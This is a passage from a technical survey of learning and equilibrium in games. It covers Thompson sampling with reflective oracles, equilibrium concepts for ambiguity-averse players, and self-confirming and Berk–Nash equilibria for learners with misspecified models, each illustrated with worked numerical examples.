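A player may also have to learn the rules and payoffs, and may not know that other players exist. It then needs a prior over whole environments, and Leike and colleagues include every environment that a program can compute with the oracle. Any computable game played with others from the class is such an environment. A Bayesian player therefore still has a grain of truth, but this is no longer enough.

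Leike and colleagues' counterexample is matching pennies between two players who don't know they are playing it. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds out of three. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. Neither does, because each player's prior gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the player keeps to its pattern and gives no reward ever again once the player departs from it. They call such a prior dogmatic.

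A patient second player expects about 1/3 per round from always showing heads. Departing from this can earn at most 1 per round, so the player won't do it if it believes with probability above 2/3 that departing leads to permanent zeros. While it keeps showing heads, the feared environment makes the same predictions as the true one, so no observation is evidence against the feared environment. Both players come to predict play correctly, yet neither gets close to a best response. A player who knew the game could not hold this belief, because it would know that tossing a coin secures 1/2 on average.

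Thompson sampling avoids this failure by exploring more. The player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment, then updates its beliefs and draws again. It keeps each draw long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cover 99% of it. In the example above, the second player will eventually draw an environment in which departing from its pattern is profitable, depart from it, and discover that the feared punishment doesn't follow.

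Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over this class of environments, they converge to equilibrium in any computable game, in the sense that for every ε, the probability that a given player's policy is an ε-best response to the others tends to 1. The game need not be repeated and can have any finite number of players. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to 1, a condition the earlier paper missed. If they summed to 0.9, a tenth of the draws would produce no environment, and the player's behavior would be undefined.

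This guarantee compares a player's expected future payoff with the best it could still achieve, so it ignores losses from earlier mistakes. Against grim trigger, a Thompson sampler may well try defection and lose the opponent's cooperation forever. Constant defection is then its best response, so the outcome satisfies the theorem even though the player now gets 1 per round when it could have had 2. Regret, as defined in learning theory, would include the whole loss. As with known games, the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

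### How an algorithm can approximate the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit-computable. This means some algorithm produces a sequence of approximations that converges to the oracle, although we can never tell how close the current one is.

Their algorithm works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k it has provisional answer probabilities for the first k questions, each a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether their behavior so far contradicts the answers. If there is no contradiction, it adds the next question and refines the earlier probabilities slightly. If every way of continuing leads to a contradiction, it goes back and tries a different answer to an earlier question. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the algorithm revises it only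 finitely often, and the answers converge.

Some limit-computable strategies therefore have the convergence properties above. It also follows that a reflective oracle is much weaker than a halting oracle, since its freedom to randomize removes the information that would reveal whether a program stops. Leike and colleagues take limit-computability as a sign that their result could lead to practical methods. But limit-computability gives no bound on how long a good approximation takes, and a real player has to move after a finite time.

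### One oracle for all players

Infra-Bayesian researchers object that all players must use the same reflective oracle, even though a vast number exist and the theory gives no reason to prefer any one. The papers on reflective oracles themselves support the second point. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle can assign any behavior to a program that never stops, so every strategy, even one that no ordinary program could carry out, belongs to some oracle's class. But each oracle's class is only countable. If an opponent uses a different oracle, the player's prior may therefore give the opponent's strategy no weight, and so lack a grain of truth.

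The results are still general in that they cover every computable game and allow players to have different priors, which Meulemans and colleagues count as an advantage of reflective oracles over their own proposal. Opponents that are ordinary programs don't need to share an oracle with the player, because every reflective oracle's class contains all computable strategies. The objection therefore matters only for opponents who reason in the same way as the player, but these are the opponents that make the grain-of-truth problem hard.

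Approximability doesn't resolve the objection either. The search algorithm has to go through questions and candidate answers in some order, and two players who use different orders may end up with different oracles. To guarantee the same oracle, they would have to agree on the details of the algorithm beforehand.

Wyeth and colleagues concede most of this, calling the shared oracle a critical assumption that they find hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or subagents within a single mind. The construction proves that a very large class of strategies can support consistent mutual beliefs, but it does not explain how separately designed learners would come to share an oracle. This gap is substantial because the choice of oracle can decide which equilibrium the learners play in a game like the stag hunt.

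## Equilibrium between players who are ambiguous about each other

Players who share a reflective oracle still need a probability for everything their opponents might do. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied players who know only roughly what to expect from each other and plan for the worst case. The economists' definitions of equilibrium are mostly for one-shot games, but they also make sense for repeated games if each whole policy counts as a single action.

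In a Nash equilibrium, each player has correct beliefs about the others' strategies and plays a best response to those beliefs. If the belief is a credal set, a best response is a strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff, as under the maximin rule. It is less obvious what it should mean for a set of many strategies to be correct, and definitions of equilibrium differ mainly on this point.

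Some economists express ambiguity with a capacity instead of a credal set. A capacity gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, but the weights of an event and its opposite may add to less than 1. For example, a hunter may give weight 0.6 to the other hunter choosing stag and 0.1 to their choosing hare. The missing 0.3 is the ambiguity, and an ambiguity-averse player evaluates each action by adding it to the weight of whichever outcome is worse for that action. Eichberger and Kelsey (2006), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, explain that for convex capacities, the usual kind for ambiguity-averse players, this gives an action the same value as its worst case over a credal set. Here the credal set contains all probabilities of stag from 0.6 to 0.9.

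### A stag hunt with some doubt

Suppose a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Each hunter believes that the other will hunt stag, except for a share ε of anything. The credal set then consists of all mixtures

(1 − ε) · stag + ε · q

where q can be any distribution over stag and hare. In the worst case q is always hare, so hunting stag is worth 4(1 − ε), while hunting hare is worth 3. Joint stag hunting therefore survives only if ε is at most 1/4. If each hunter instead expects hare except for a share ε, stag is worth 0 in the worst case, so joint hare hunting survives at every ε.

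Rothe (2010), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games*, interprets ε as doubt about the opponent's rationality and measures the robustness of a Nash equilibrium by the largest ε at which it remains an equilibrium. This is 1/4 for stag and 1 for hare. The measure can rank equilibria differently from other standards of safety. In one of Rothe's games, two players get 5 each if both choose A and 3 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 1. A has the higher joint payoff and is the better choice against an opponent who tosses a coin, but joint B remains an equilibrium at every ε, while joint A does so only up to ε = 4/5.

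Eichberger and Kelsey also allow for optimists, who give some of the missing weight to the best outcome. They consider games in which a player benefits when others choose higher actions, and then also gains more from choosing a higher action. With enough ambiguity, only one equilibrium remains, near the bottom of the original range if players are pessimistic and near the top if they are optimistic. In the stag hunt, a complete optimist who puts weight 1 − ε on the other player choosing hare gives the remaining ε to the best outcome. This optimist values stag at 4ε, so switches to stag once ε exceeds 3/4.

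### What a belief set may contain

Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, requires each player's belief set to contain the strategies the others actually use. The result is Nash equilibrium if every set contains just one distribution, while everyone plays a maximin strategy if every set contains all distributions.

Intermediate sets can support outcomes of neither kind. Suppose two patient players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both hold the earlier infra-Bayesian hypothesis, that the other answers cooperation with cooperation and may otherwise do anything. Both then always cooperate, so their beliefs are true and their strategies meet Klibanoff's conditions. These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because the other player would never retaliate and so either could gain by defecting. Neither defects, because each player's hypothesis allows for retaliation.

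Klibanoff's basic definition also lets players worry about actions that no sensible opponent would take. In another of Rothe's games, the second player gets 1 for going left and 0 for going right, whatever the first player does. The first player can play safe and get 0, or gamble and get 1 if the second goes left and −99 if the second goes right. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player gambles. But if the first player gives more than 1/100 of its belief to the possibility that the second might do anything, it plays safe. Klibanoff's stricter version rules this out by excluding strategies that repeated elimination of dominated strategies would remove.

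Lo (1995), in *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty*, goes further and requires everything in a belief set to be a best response for the opponent, given the opponent's own beliefs. A player can then be unsure only about which best response the opponent will pick. If the opponent has more than one, the set may omit the strategy the opponent actually uses. In the stag hunt with ε strictly between 0 and 1/4, stag is the only best response, so Lo's definition does not permit the doubt about hare. To isolate the effect of ambiguity aversion, Lo assumes that players know as much about each other as in the standard justifications of Nash equilibrium.

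*Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1994) and *Ambiguous Games* (Marinacci, 2000) represent beliefs as capacities and require only the strategies in the support of a player's belief to be best responses. Eichberger and Kelsey point out that the two papers define the support differently. For Dow and Werlang, it is a smallest set of strategies whose complement has weight 0. In terms of credal sets, their equilibrium therefore requires at least one distribution in the set to put all its probability on best responses. Marinacci's support contains each strategy that has positive weight on its own, so every distribution in the credal set gives it some probability.

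In the stag hunt, both definitions give stag alone as the support, so both allow joint stag hunting for ε up to 1/4. They give different supports if a hunter knows nothing about the other. Each action on its own then has weight 0, so Marinacci's support is empty, while Dow and Werlang's definition allows either stag alone or hare alone.

| | Must the belief set contain what the others actually play? | May it contain strategies that are not best responses? |
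|---|---|---|
| Klibanoff | Yes | Yes |
| Lo | Only if the opponent has a single best response | No |
| Dow and Werlang | Not necessarily, but some distribution in it must put all its weight on best responses | Yes, outside the support |
| Marinacci | Not necessarily, but every distribution in it must give some weight to each strategy in the support | Yes, outside the support |

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) builds each player's set around the others' actual play and controls its size with a single parameter. Its equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium at size zero and to maximin strategies as the size grows without limit. *Equilibrium for max-plus payoff* (2026) proves that an equilibrium with capacities exists even if players don't average payoffs in the usual way. Instead, they look for the payoff level t that maximizes t plus the logarithm of the weight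 they give to getting at least t.

### Randomizing as a hedge

A Bayesian who assigns probability ε to the opponent hunting hare behaves exactly like the ambiguous stag hunter, because an opponent who hunts hare is the worst case for hunting stag and doesn't affect the payoff from hunting hare. Ambiguity has more interesting effects when different actions have different worst cases.

Suppose the first player in matching pennies thinks that the opponent will show heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. Showing heads is then worth 0.4 in the worst case and showing tails 0.3, but tossing a fair coin is worth exactly 1/2 whatever the opponent does. The player therefore strictly prefers to toss a coin. In Foster and Young's impossibility result, small random changes to the payoffs stop Bayesians from randomizing. Such changes would only slightly alter the ambiguous player's best mixture.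 But if the player's belief set shrinks to a single forecast as it gathers data, they stop it from randomizing too.

Dow and Werlang consider only pure strategies, so their players can't hedge by randomizing. Lo suggests that whether players should be able to hedge depends on the order in which they imagine themselves moving. Tossing a coin is a hedge if the player thinks the opponent's choice is already fixed when the coin lands. If the player thinks the opponent chooses afterwards, the standard theory of ambiguity aversion doesn't determine whether randomizing helps.

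Lo finds that ambiguity has little visible effect in two-player games, even when players can hedge. In each of his two-player equilibria, one can select a single distribution from each player's belief set so that the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Every best response to a belief set is also a best response to the distribution selected from it. An observer who sees only what the players do in a single game therefore can't tell that they are ambiguity-averse. The players feel no better off than in that Nash equilibrium, and may feel worse off, because each values its prospects at their worst case.

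### Cooperation before a known last round

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, rational players defect in that round whatever has happened before. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the beginning. Dow and Werlang show that ambiguity can make this argument fail even if the game lasts only two rounds. The 1992 version of their paper gives two definitions of equilibrium, and the result holds under only one.

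A small example with the usual payoffs shows how such a failure can occur. Let s be the strategy of cooperating in the first round and defecting in the second. Let r be the strategy of defecting in the first round and then copying the other player's first move. Each player expects s, but gives r a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The total payoffs over the two rounds are:

| | Against s | Against r |
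|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 3 |
| Defect twice | 4 | 2 |

Defecting twice is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 in the worst case, and cooperating first is worth 3. Cooperating in the second round never helps, so s is the best response, and both players cooperate once. Each player's belief set contains the truth, that the other plays s for certain. A Bayesian would cooperate first only if it believed r was at least as likely as s, and that belief would be badly wrong. Lo's definition excludes the example, because r can cooperate in the last round and isn't a best response.

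The example depends on which strategies the players consider possible. Suppose each expects the other to play s with probability 1 − ε and an arbitrary strategy with probability ε. The worst case is then an opponent who always defects with probability ε, so cooperating first is worth 3 − 2ε and defecting twice is worth 4 − 2ε, which is better for every ε. Ambiguity therefore sustains cooperation here only if the players fear an opponent who punishes defection more than they fear one who always defects.

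In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained cooperation in finitely repeated games by assuming that players assign a small prior probability to the opponent being a particular irrational type. Rothe objects that without a theory of irrational behavior, any choice of type is arbitrary. Using a belief set requires a less specific assumption, but the modeler still has to choose which beliefs to include.

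### Ambiguity on purpose

Even under Lo's strict definition, ambiguity can lead to cooperation that no Nash equilibrium allows when there is a third player. His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a third party decides who benefits from defecting. Suppose, for illustration, that the first two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a player who cooperates alone gets 0. If the third party chooses X, a lone defector gets 5 if it is the first player and 0 if it is the second. If the third party chooses Y, these payoffs are reversed.

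Suppose both players agree that the probability of X is p. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5p to the first player and 5(1 − p) to the second. These add up to 5, so at least one player values defecting at 2.5 or more, which is more than the 2 from cooperating. That player defects, so the other does too, and in every Nash equilibrium both get 1. Now suppose they know only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst case is p = 0.3 for the first player and p = 0.7 for the second, so each values defecting against a cooperator at 1.5, and both cooperate and get 2.

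Lo treats the third party as nature. Riedel and Sass (2014), in *Ellsberg Games*, let players create the ambiguity themselves. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), instead of using a device with known odds, such as a fair coin, a player in their approach may commit to one with imprecise odds. Riedel and Sass call these imprecise devices Ellsberg urns, after Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments about bets on urns of unknown composition.

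In Lo's game, a third party who wants the other two to cooperate could announce a draw from an urn of 100 balls, where red means X and black means Y. At least 30 balls are red, at least 30 are black, and somebody secretly chooses the colors of the other 40. As long as the other two cooperate, the draw doesn't affect anyone's payoff, so the third party can't do better with another device. This secures their cooperation, which no lottery with known odds could do, and each of them gets 2 instead of 1.

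The commitment is essential. If the players expect the third party to discard the urn after a defection and toss a fair coin, defecting alone is worth 2.5 to each of them and cooperation collapses. The third player also matters, because Sophie Bade showed in 2011 that in two-player games, the equilibrium behavior of players with ambiguous strategies is observationally equivalent to that of ambiguity-neutral players.

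### Plans that new information overturns

Most of these concepts assume that players choose once and stick to their choice. In a game with several stages, an ambiguity-averse player may abandon a plan it thought best at the start, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

For example, suppose an opponent takes road A with probability 1/3, and otherwise takes road B or road C with unknown odds. If the opponent takes C, the player wins 1 automatically. Otherwise, the player learns that the opponent didn't take C and must guess between A and B, winning 1 if the guess is correct. Before the player learns anything, the best plan is to guess B, which wins if the opponent takes B or C and so has a probability of exactly 2/3 of winning. Planning to guess A wins with probability only 1/3 in the worst case, where the opponent never takes C.

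Now the player learns that the opponent did not take C. If it updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, the probability of A can be anything from 1/3 to 1. Guessing B is worth 0 in the worst case, while tossing a coin between A and B is worth 1/2. The player therefore drops its plan and tosses a coin. Judged from before the update, this is a mistake, because a plan that includes the coin toss is worth only 1/2. If opponents foresee the switch, they will not respond to the original plan, so that plan can't be part of an equilibrium.

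The ambiguity about B was harmless at the start because the automatic win on C offset it, but the update removes this offset. Klibanoff cites a theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that no rule for updating sets of distributions can guarantee consistency in general. A player could instead choose a policy for the whole game at the start and judge every later move by what that policy guarantees overall. In the example, such a player guesses B even after learning that the opponent didn't take C. The infra-Bayesian guarantees also compare whole policies.

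*Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in extensive games* describes another way ambiguity can arise during play. A player may begin with precise expectations about a rational opponent. If the opponent then does something no rational player would do, the player has no basis for assigning probabilities to what comes next. Yet in the standard theory, a threat deters only because of what players expect to happen after such a deviation.

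Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, deal with updating in games where players may also be unsure about each other's payoffs or private information. Their players do not consider only the worst case. They give each possible distribution p a weight μ(p), calculate the expected utility u(p) it would give them, and maximize

Σ μ(p) φ(u(p))

where φ is an increasing, concave function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary Bayesian behavior. The more sharply φ curves, the more the player dislikes strategies whose value depends on which distribution is true, and in the limit of extreme curvature it follows the maximin rule. Their equilibrium for games with several stages requires each player's strategy to be optimal at every point where the player might have to act, as well as at the start. To make this possible, the update of the weights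 takes into account the player's original plan, and not just the new information.

These equilibria can include behavior that Bayesian players would never show. Hanany and colleagues construct a three-player game in which a certain course of play can occur in equilibrium if two of the players are sufficiently ambiguity-averse, but not if those two are ambiguity-neutral, even when equilibrium only requires plans to be optimal at the start.

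In other cases, ambiguity-averse players behave like players who disagree. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) studies players whose risk measures amount to taking a worst case over a set of distributions. It shows that their equilibria are also equilibria among risk-neutral Bayesians with different subjective beliefs, which may not come from a common prior.

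### Where the ambiguity comes from

These concepts identify stable combinations of strategies and beliefs, but they do not describe how learners would reach them. The weaker definitions also allow many such combinations. Klibanoff shows that a game has a unique equilibrium in his sense only if it has a unique Nash equilibrium in which each player uses its only maximin strategy. Lo adds that in two-player games, the players' complete ignorance of each other is always consistent with both Klibanoff's definition and Dow and Werlang's. Lo's own definition is stronger, but he justifies it by assuming that players know each other's beliefs and know that the others are rational. A learner would somehow have to acquire this knowledge.

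Marinacci attributes ambiguity to features outside the formal game, particularly "past experience, preplay communication, cultural norms". For two learning programs, the obvious source is past experience. In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on whether ε is above or below 1/4, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't specify how much a hundred rounds of joint stag hunting should reduce ε. A player who starts with ε above 1/4 and hunts hare also never learns how the other would respond to a stag hunter. Self-confirming equilibrium partly addresses this problem by requiring beliefs to fit what players observe.

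## Resting points of learners with partial or wrong models

The economist Frank Hahn argued in 1973 that equilibrium requires that new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theories. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) traces a line of research from this idea to current work on learners with wrong models. Theories that people have stopped revising may still be wrong, either because a learner sees only the consequences of the actions taken or because none of its models fits the world. In both cases, play can settle on outcomes that occur in no Nash equilibrium.

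### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, point out that players who repeat such an equilibrium never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs, even if they are wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes.

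Two patient players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are in such an equilibrium if they always cooperate because each wrongly believes that the other plays grim trigger. Kalai and Lehrer's repair replaces the unused parts of the players' strategies with what the players believe about them. Both players then play grim trigger, which is a Nash equilibrium, and they still cooperate in every round.

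The repair can fail with three players. Suppose two partners own a business. Each year the first partner can sue to dissolve it, and if the first doesn't, the second can. If neither sues, each gets 1. If one sues, a judge who doesn't know which partner filed awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. The judge has no stake in the ruling.

The first partner believes that the judge would favor the second, and the second believes that the judge would favor the first. Each expects to get 0 from suing, so neither sues, the judge never rules, and both beliefs persist. No Nash equilibrium has this outcome. If the judge favors the first partner with probability p, the first partner refrains from suing only if 3p is at most 1, and the second only if 3(1 − p) is at most 1. Then p would have to be both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, which is impossible. Both beliefs could be correct only if the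 judge ruled against whichever partner sued, but the judge doesn't know who sued.

A single lawsuit would settle the question, but whoever filed it would expect to lose 1 that year. A patient partner with some doubt about the judge might sue to find out, although the other partner would learn from the ruling too.

### Why ambiguity aversion adds resting points

The partners hold precise beliefs about a judge they have never seen act. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) considers players who know that their data leave such questions open. Players are matched at random from large populations in each round, so they have no reason to influence a particular opponent. A player who sticks to one strategy eventually learns how often each observation follows it, but cannot rule out any distribution of opponents' strategies that would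 produce the same frequencies. In equilibrium, each strategy in use must be a best response to some belief over these distributions. The players evaluate strategies with the formula that Hanany and colleagues use, in which a concave function φ expresses aversion to ambiguity.

In one game, the first player can stay out or enter one of two versions of matching pennies. The payoff from staying out can vary a little, and 1.2 is a convenient value.

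| | If the coins match | If they don't | Average against a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| High stakes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay out | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An ambiguity-neutral player who assigns probability m to heads in the high-stakes game expects 4m from showing heads and 4(1 − m) from showing tails, and one of these is at least 2. In the low-stakes game, both sides must come up equally often in equilibrium, so a player there has learned that it earns 1.5 and switches to the high-stakes game. Ambiguity-neutral players therefore play only the high-stakes game in a self-confirming equilibrium.

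Now let φ be the square root, and suppose that a player in the low-stakes game has never tried the high-stakes one. It thinks that the opponents there either all show heads or all show tails, with equal probability. Showing either side is then worth

(½√4 + ½√0)² = 1

which is less than 1.5, so the player stays where it is. It would not stay out altogether, because whatever it believes about the low-stakes game, one of the two sides is worth at least 1.46 there. But a player who considers only the worst case may stay out forever. Having never entered, it regards every behavior of the opponents as possible, so it values each side at 1 in the low-stakes game and at 0 in the high-stakes game.

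Battigalli and colleagues prove in general that making players more averse to ambiguity preserves all existing self-confirming equilibria and may add new ones. Let s\* be a strategy that a player keeps using and s one that it has not tried. Let V be the value that a less averse player gives to a strategy and V′ the value that a more averse player gives to it, with the same beliefs. Then

V′(s\*) = V(s\*) ≥ V(s) ≥ V′(s)

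The equality holds because the player has learned the payoff odds of s\*. Every distribution it still considers possible gives s\* the same expected payoff, so aversion to ambiguity does not change how it values s\*. The first inequality holds because s\* was a best response for the less averse player. The second holds because the expected payoff of s may differ across these distributions, and a more averse player discounts s more heavily when it does. So s\* is also a best response for the more averse player.

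The equality requires players to observe their own payoffs. If the first player never found out whether the coins matched, it would learn nothing about either game from experience. A worst-case player would then always stay out, which an ambiguity-neutral player never does, so the two kinds of player would have no equilibrium in common.

The players also cannot randomize. If they could, a worst-case player could toss a coin in the high-stakes game and secure an average of 2, so it would have no reason to stay out.

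If players learn the same amount whatever they do, all these equilibria coincide with Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the stag hunt, for example, a hunter who hunts hare still sees what the other hunter did, and so learns what hunting stag would have earned. Hunters who choose whole policies for a repeated game do not learn the same amount from every choice, because a hunter who always hunts hare never sees how the other would respond to a run of stag hunting.

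In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) provide a learning foundation for these equilibria, which can arise even when an ambiguity-averse decision maker experiments actively and plans ahead.

### The best-fitting wrong model

So far the truth has always been among the possibilities that players consider. When it is not, a Bayesian learner usually still becomes confident. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin repeatedly, and a learner is sure that its probability of heads is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the learner's beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If Q(y) is the true probability of an observation y and Q_θ(y) its probability under model θ, the divergence is

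K(θ) = Σ Q(y) ln [Q(y) / Q_θ(y)]

This is the average rate at which evidence builds up against the model, compared with the truth. For the fair coin, this rate is 0.020 for the model 0.6 and 0.087 for the model 0.3, so after 100 tosses the data typically favor 0.6 over 0.3 by a factor of about e^6.7, or 800. The learner ends up practically certain that the probability of heads is 0.6.

In a game, the data also depend on what the player does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, therefore weight the divergence after each action by the probability σ(a) with which the player takes it:

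K(θ, σ) = Σₐ σ(a) Σ_y Q(y|a) ln [Q(y|a) / Q_θ(y|a)]

Here Q(y|a) is the true probability of observing y after action a, given how the others play, and Q_θ(y|a) is its probability under the player's model θ. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to a belief that gives weight only to models with the lowest K. Every finite game has such an equilibrium under mild conditions on the models.

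Actions that a player never takes have weight zero in K, so a model can be badly wrong about them and still fit best. Therefore, if each player's models include the true one, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a self-confirming equilibrium. If the best-fitting models also predict the same consequences for every action, it is a Nash equilibrium.

### Tit-for-tat mistaken for a coin

Suppose a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma faces tit-for-tat, but in all of its models the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability θ in each round, independently of everything else. Nachbar's matching-pennies players have the same kind of belief. In each model, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in the current round and doesn't affect later rounds. So the player defects from the start, however patient it is.

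Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and defects from then on. If the player's prior over θ is uniform, its forecast of cooperation after n rounds is 2/(n + 2), which has fallen to 2% after 98 rounds. Against an opponent who always defects, the divergence is

K(θ) = ln [1 / (1 − θ)]

It reaches its minimum of zero at θ = 0. Defecting is a best response to this belief, so the player has reached a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It earns 1 per round, although steady cooperation would earn 2. (Strictly speaking, Esponda and Pouzo define their equilibrium for repetitions of a one-shot problem, in which the opponent's response cannot depend on the previous round. Once the player always defects, every round is the same and the definition applies.)

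The player's forecasts are now perfect, so nothing in the data contradicts its models. Occasional cooperation would not help either. Suppose the player cooperates by accident in a random tenth of all rounds. Tit-for-tat then cooperates in the round after each accident, so the best-fitting θ is 0.1. On average, the player earns 1.2 when it defects and 0.2 when it cooperates, exactly as its model predicts. Each accident also earns it an extra 2 in the following round, which it attributes to chance. A model that took the player's own last move into account would predict tit-for-tat without error, but the player has no such model. More experiments would have corrected the two partners' beliefs about the judge, but this player is misspecified, and Esponda and Pouzo observe that a misspecified player can stay wrong even if it never stops experimenting.

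This mistake comes from a common assumption. In the learning process that leads to Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the others use the same, possibly random, strategy in every round. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge in their survey that this is generally false while the others are still learning, though it becomes accurate if their play settles down. A player who assumes this also has no reason to try to influence what the others learn. To do so, it would need a model of their learning rules, of their beliefs about its own learning rule, and so on without end. The assumption avoids this regress, but it also prevents the player from discovering that its own cooperation causes the opponent to cooperate.

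### When misspecified learning settles

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the play of such learners converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random shocks to the payoffs so that behavior changes smoothly with beliefs. It does not show that play converges.

Yaw Nyarko gave an example in 1991 where it does not. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo use, a monopolist with no costs charges a price of either 2 or 10 in each period. The monopolist's models are straight demand lines, sales = α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits the true average sales has α = 42 and β = 4, both outside those ranges.

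| Price | True average sales | True revenue | Expected revenue after long charging 2 | Expected revenue after long charging 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 68 | 68 | 54 to 60 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

After charging 2 for a long time, the monopolist settles on the line with α = 40 and β = 3, which correctly predicts sales of 34. But this line is too flat, and it predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10. The monopolist raises its price to 10 but sells only 2. After charging 10 for long enough, it comes to believe in a steeper line, under which the lower price earns more, and it switches back, so neither price lasts. If the monopolist's models had included the true one, its price would have converged to the optimum.

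The proportions in which the monopolist uses the two prices do settle. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, track the share of past periods in which a learner took each action. After t periods, one more choice changes this share by at most 1/(t + 1), so the share eventually moves almost smoothly toward whichever action is currently optimal under the best-fitting models. For the monopolist, that action is the price of 10 when the share of periods at 10 is below 1/36, and the price of 2 when that share is above 1/36. The share at 10 therefore converges to 1/36, where the best-fitting line has α = 40 and β = 10/3 and gives both prices an expected revenue of about 67. Charging 10 with probability 1/36 and 2 with probability 35/36 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, although the monopolist never actually randomizes.

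Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, find that a single action can become permanent only if it is a best response to every belief over the best-fitting models. Berk–Nash equilibrium requires it to be a best response to only one such belief. Another of Berk's examples shows why the stronger condition is needed. The coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 for the probability of heads. The two models fit equally well, so the logarithm of the odds between them follows a random walk. The learner keeps swinging between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other, so an action that is best under only one of them will not last.

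Conversely, if an action is the only best response under every best-fitting model, then for any probability below 1, there are initial beliefs from which play converges to that action with at least that probability. Fudenberg and colleagues prove both results for any level of patience. They also show that when learners believe their actions don't affect what they observe, each such action has a positive probability of becoming permanent from any prior that rules out none of the models.

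A variant of the stag hunt illustrates this. In each round, a hunter meets a stranger who can see the hunter's equipment. The stranger hunts stag with probability 0.8 if the hunter is equipped for stag, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The hunter believes that strangers hunt stag with a fixed probability, whatever the hunter does. If the hunter always hunts stag, the best-fitting probability is 0.8, which makes stag worth 1.6 against 1 for hare. If the hunter always hunts hare, the best-fitting probability is 0.2, which would make stag worth only 0.4. Each habit is optimal under the belief it produces, and the hunter can end up with either one from the same prior. If a few early strangers happen to hunt hare, the hunter may settle on hare and earn 0.6 less per round forever.

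Small errors can also have large effects. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii in which a learner learns about its ability by making an effort. Suppose its true chance of success is 0.30 plus its ability times its effort, and its ability is 0.2. The learner wrongly believes the constant is 0.29, and it thinks its ability is either 0.2 or 0.6. As it becomes more certain of its ability, it makes less effort, because there is less to find out.

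At an effort of 0.5, the true chance of success is 0.40. The learner's models predict 0.39 for low ability and 0.59 for high ability, so the evidence favors low ability, which is correct. But when the learner is nearly certain of either ability level, its effort falls, say to 0.02. The true chance is then 0.304, and the models predict 0.294 for low ability and 0.302 for high ability, so high ability fits better. The evidence therefore weakens a near-certain belief in low ability, even though it is correct, and strengthens a near-certain belief in high ability. Frick and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs converge to high ability whatever the truth is. This happens with an error of 0.01 in the constant, and with any smaller error.

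Slightly wrong beliefs can also mislead players who try to infer each other's actions. Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto consider two players who see only a joint outcome, from which they try to learn an unknown quantity. Each infers the other's action by assuming that the other shares its beliefs and plays the resulting equilibrium. The players also have fixed beliefs about a second quantity. Under some technical assumptions, if these fixed beliefs are even slightly wrong, there is zero probability that the players' beliefs about the first quantity stay near the truth.

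### Learners who doubt their models

None of these learners allows for the possibility that all of its models are wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, points out that such a learner can end up with less than it could have secured. Suppose a player in matching pennies gets 1 for matching, 0 for failing to match, and 0.4 for sitting out a round. The opponent can see the player's coin and shows the opposite side in 99 rounds out of 100. The player believes that the opponent shows heads with a fixed probability regardless of what the player does. Under any such belief, at least one of heads and tails has an expected payoff of 1/2 or more, so the player never sits out and averages 0.01 per round.

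Lanzani's learner hedges against this possibility. It still updates its beliefs μ over its models by Bayes' rule, but it gives an action a the value

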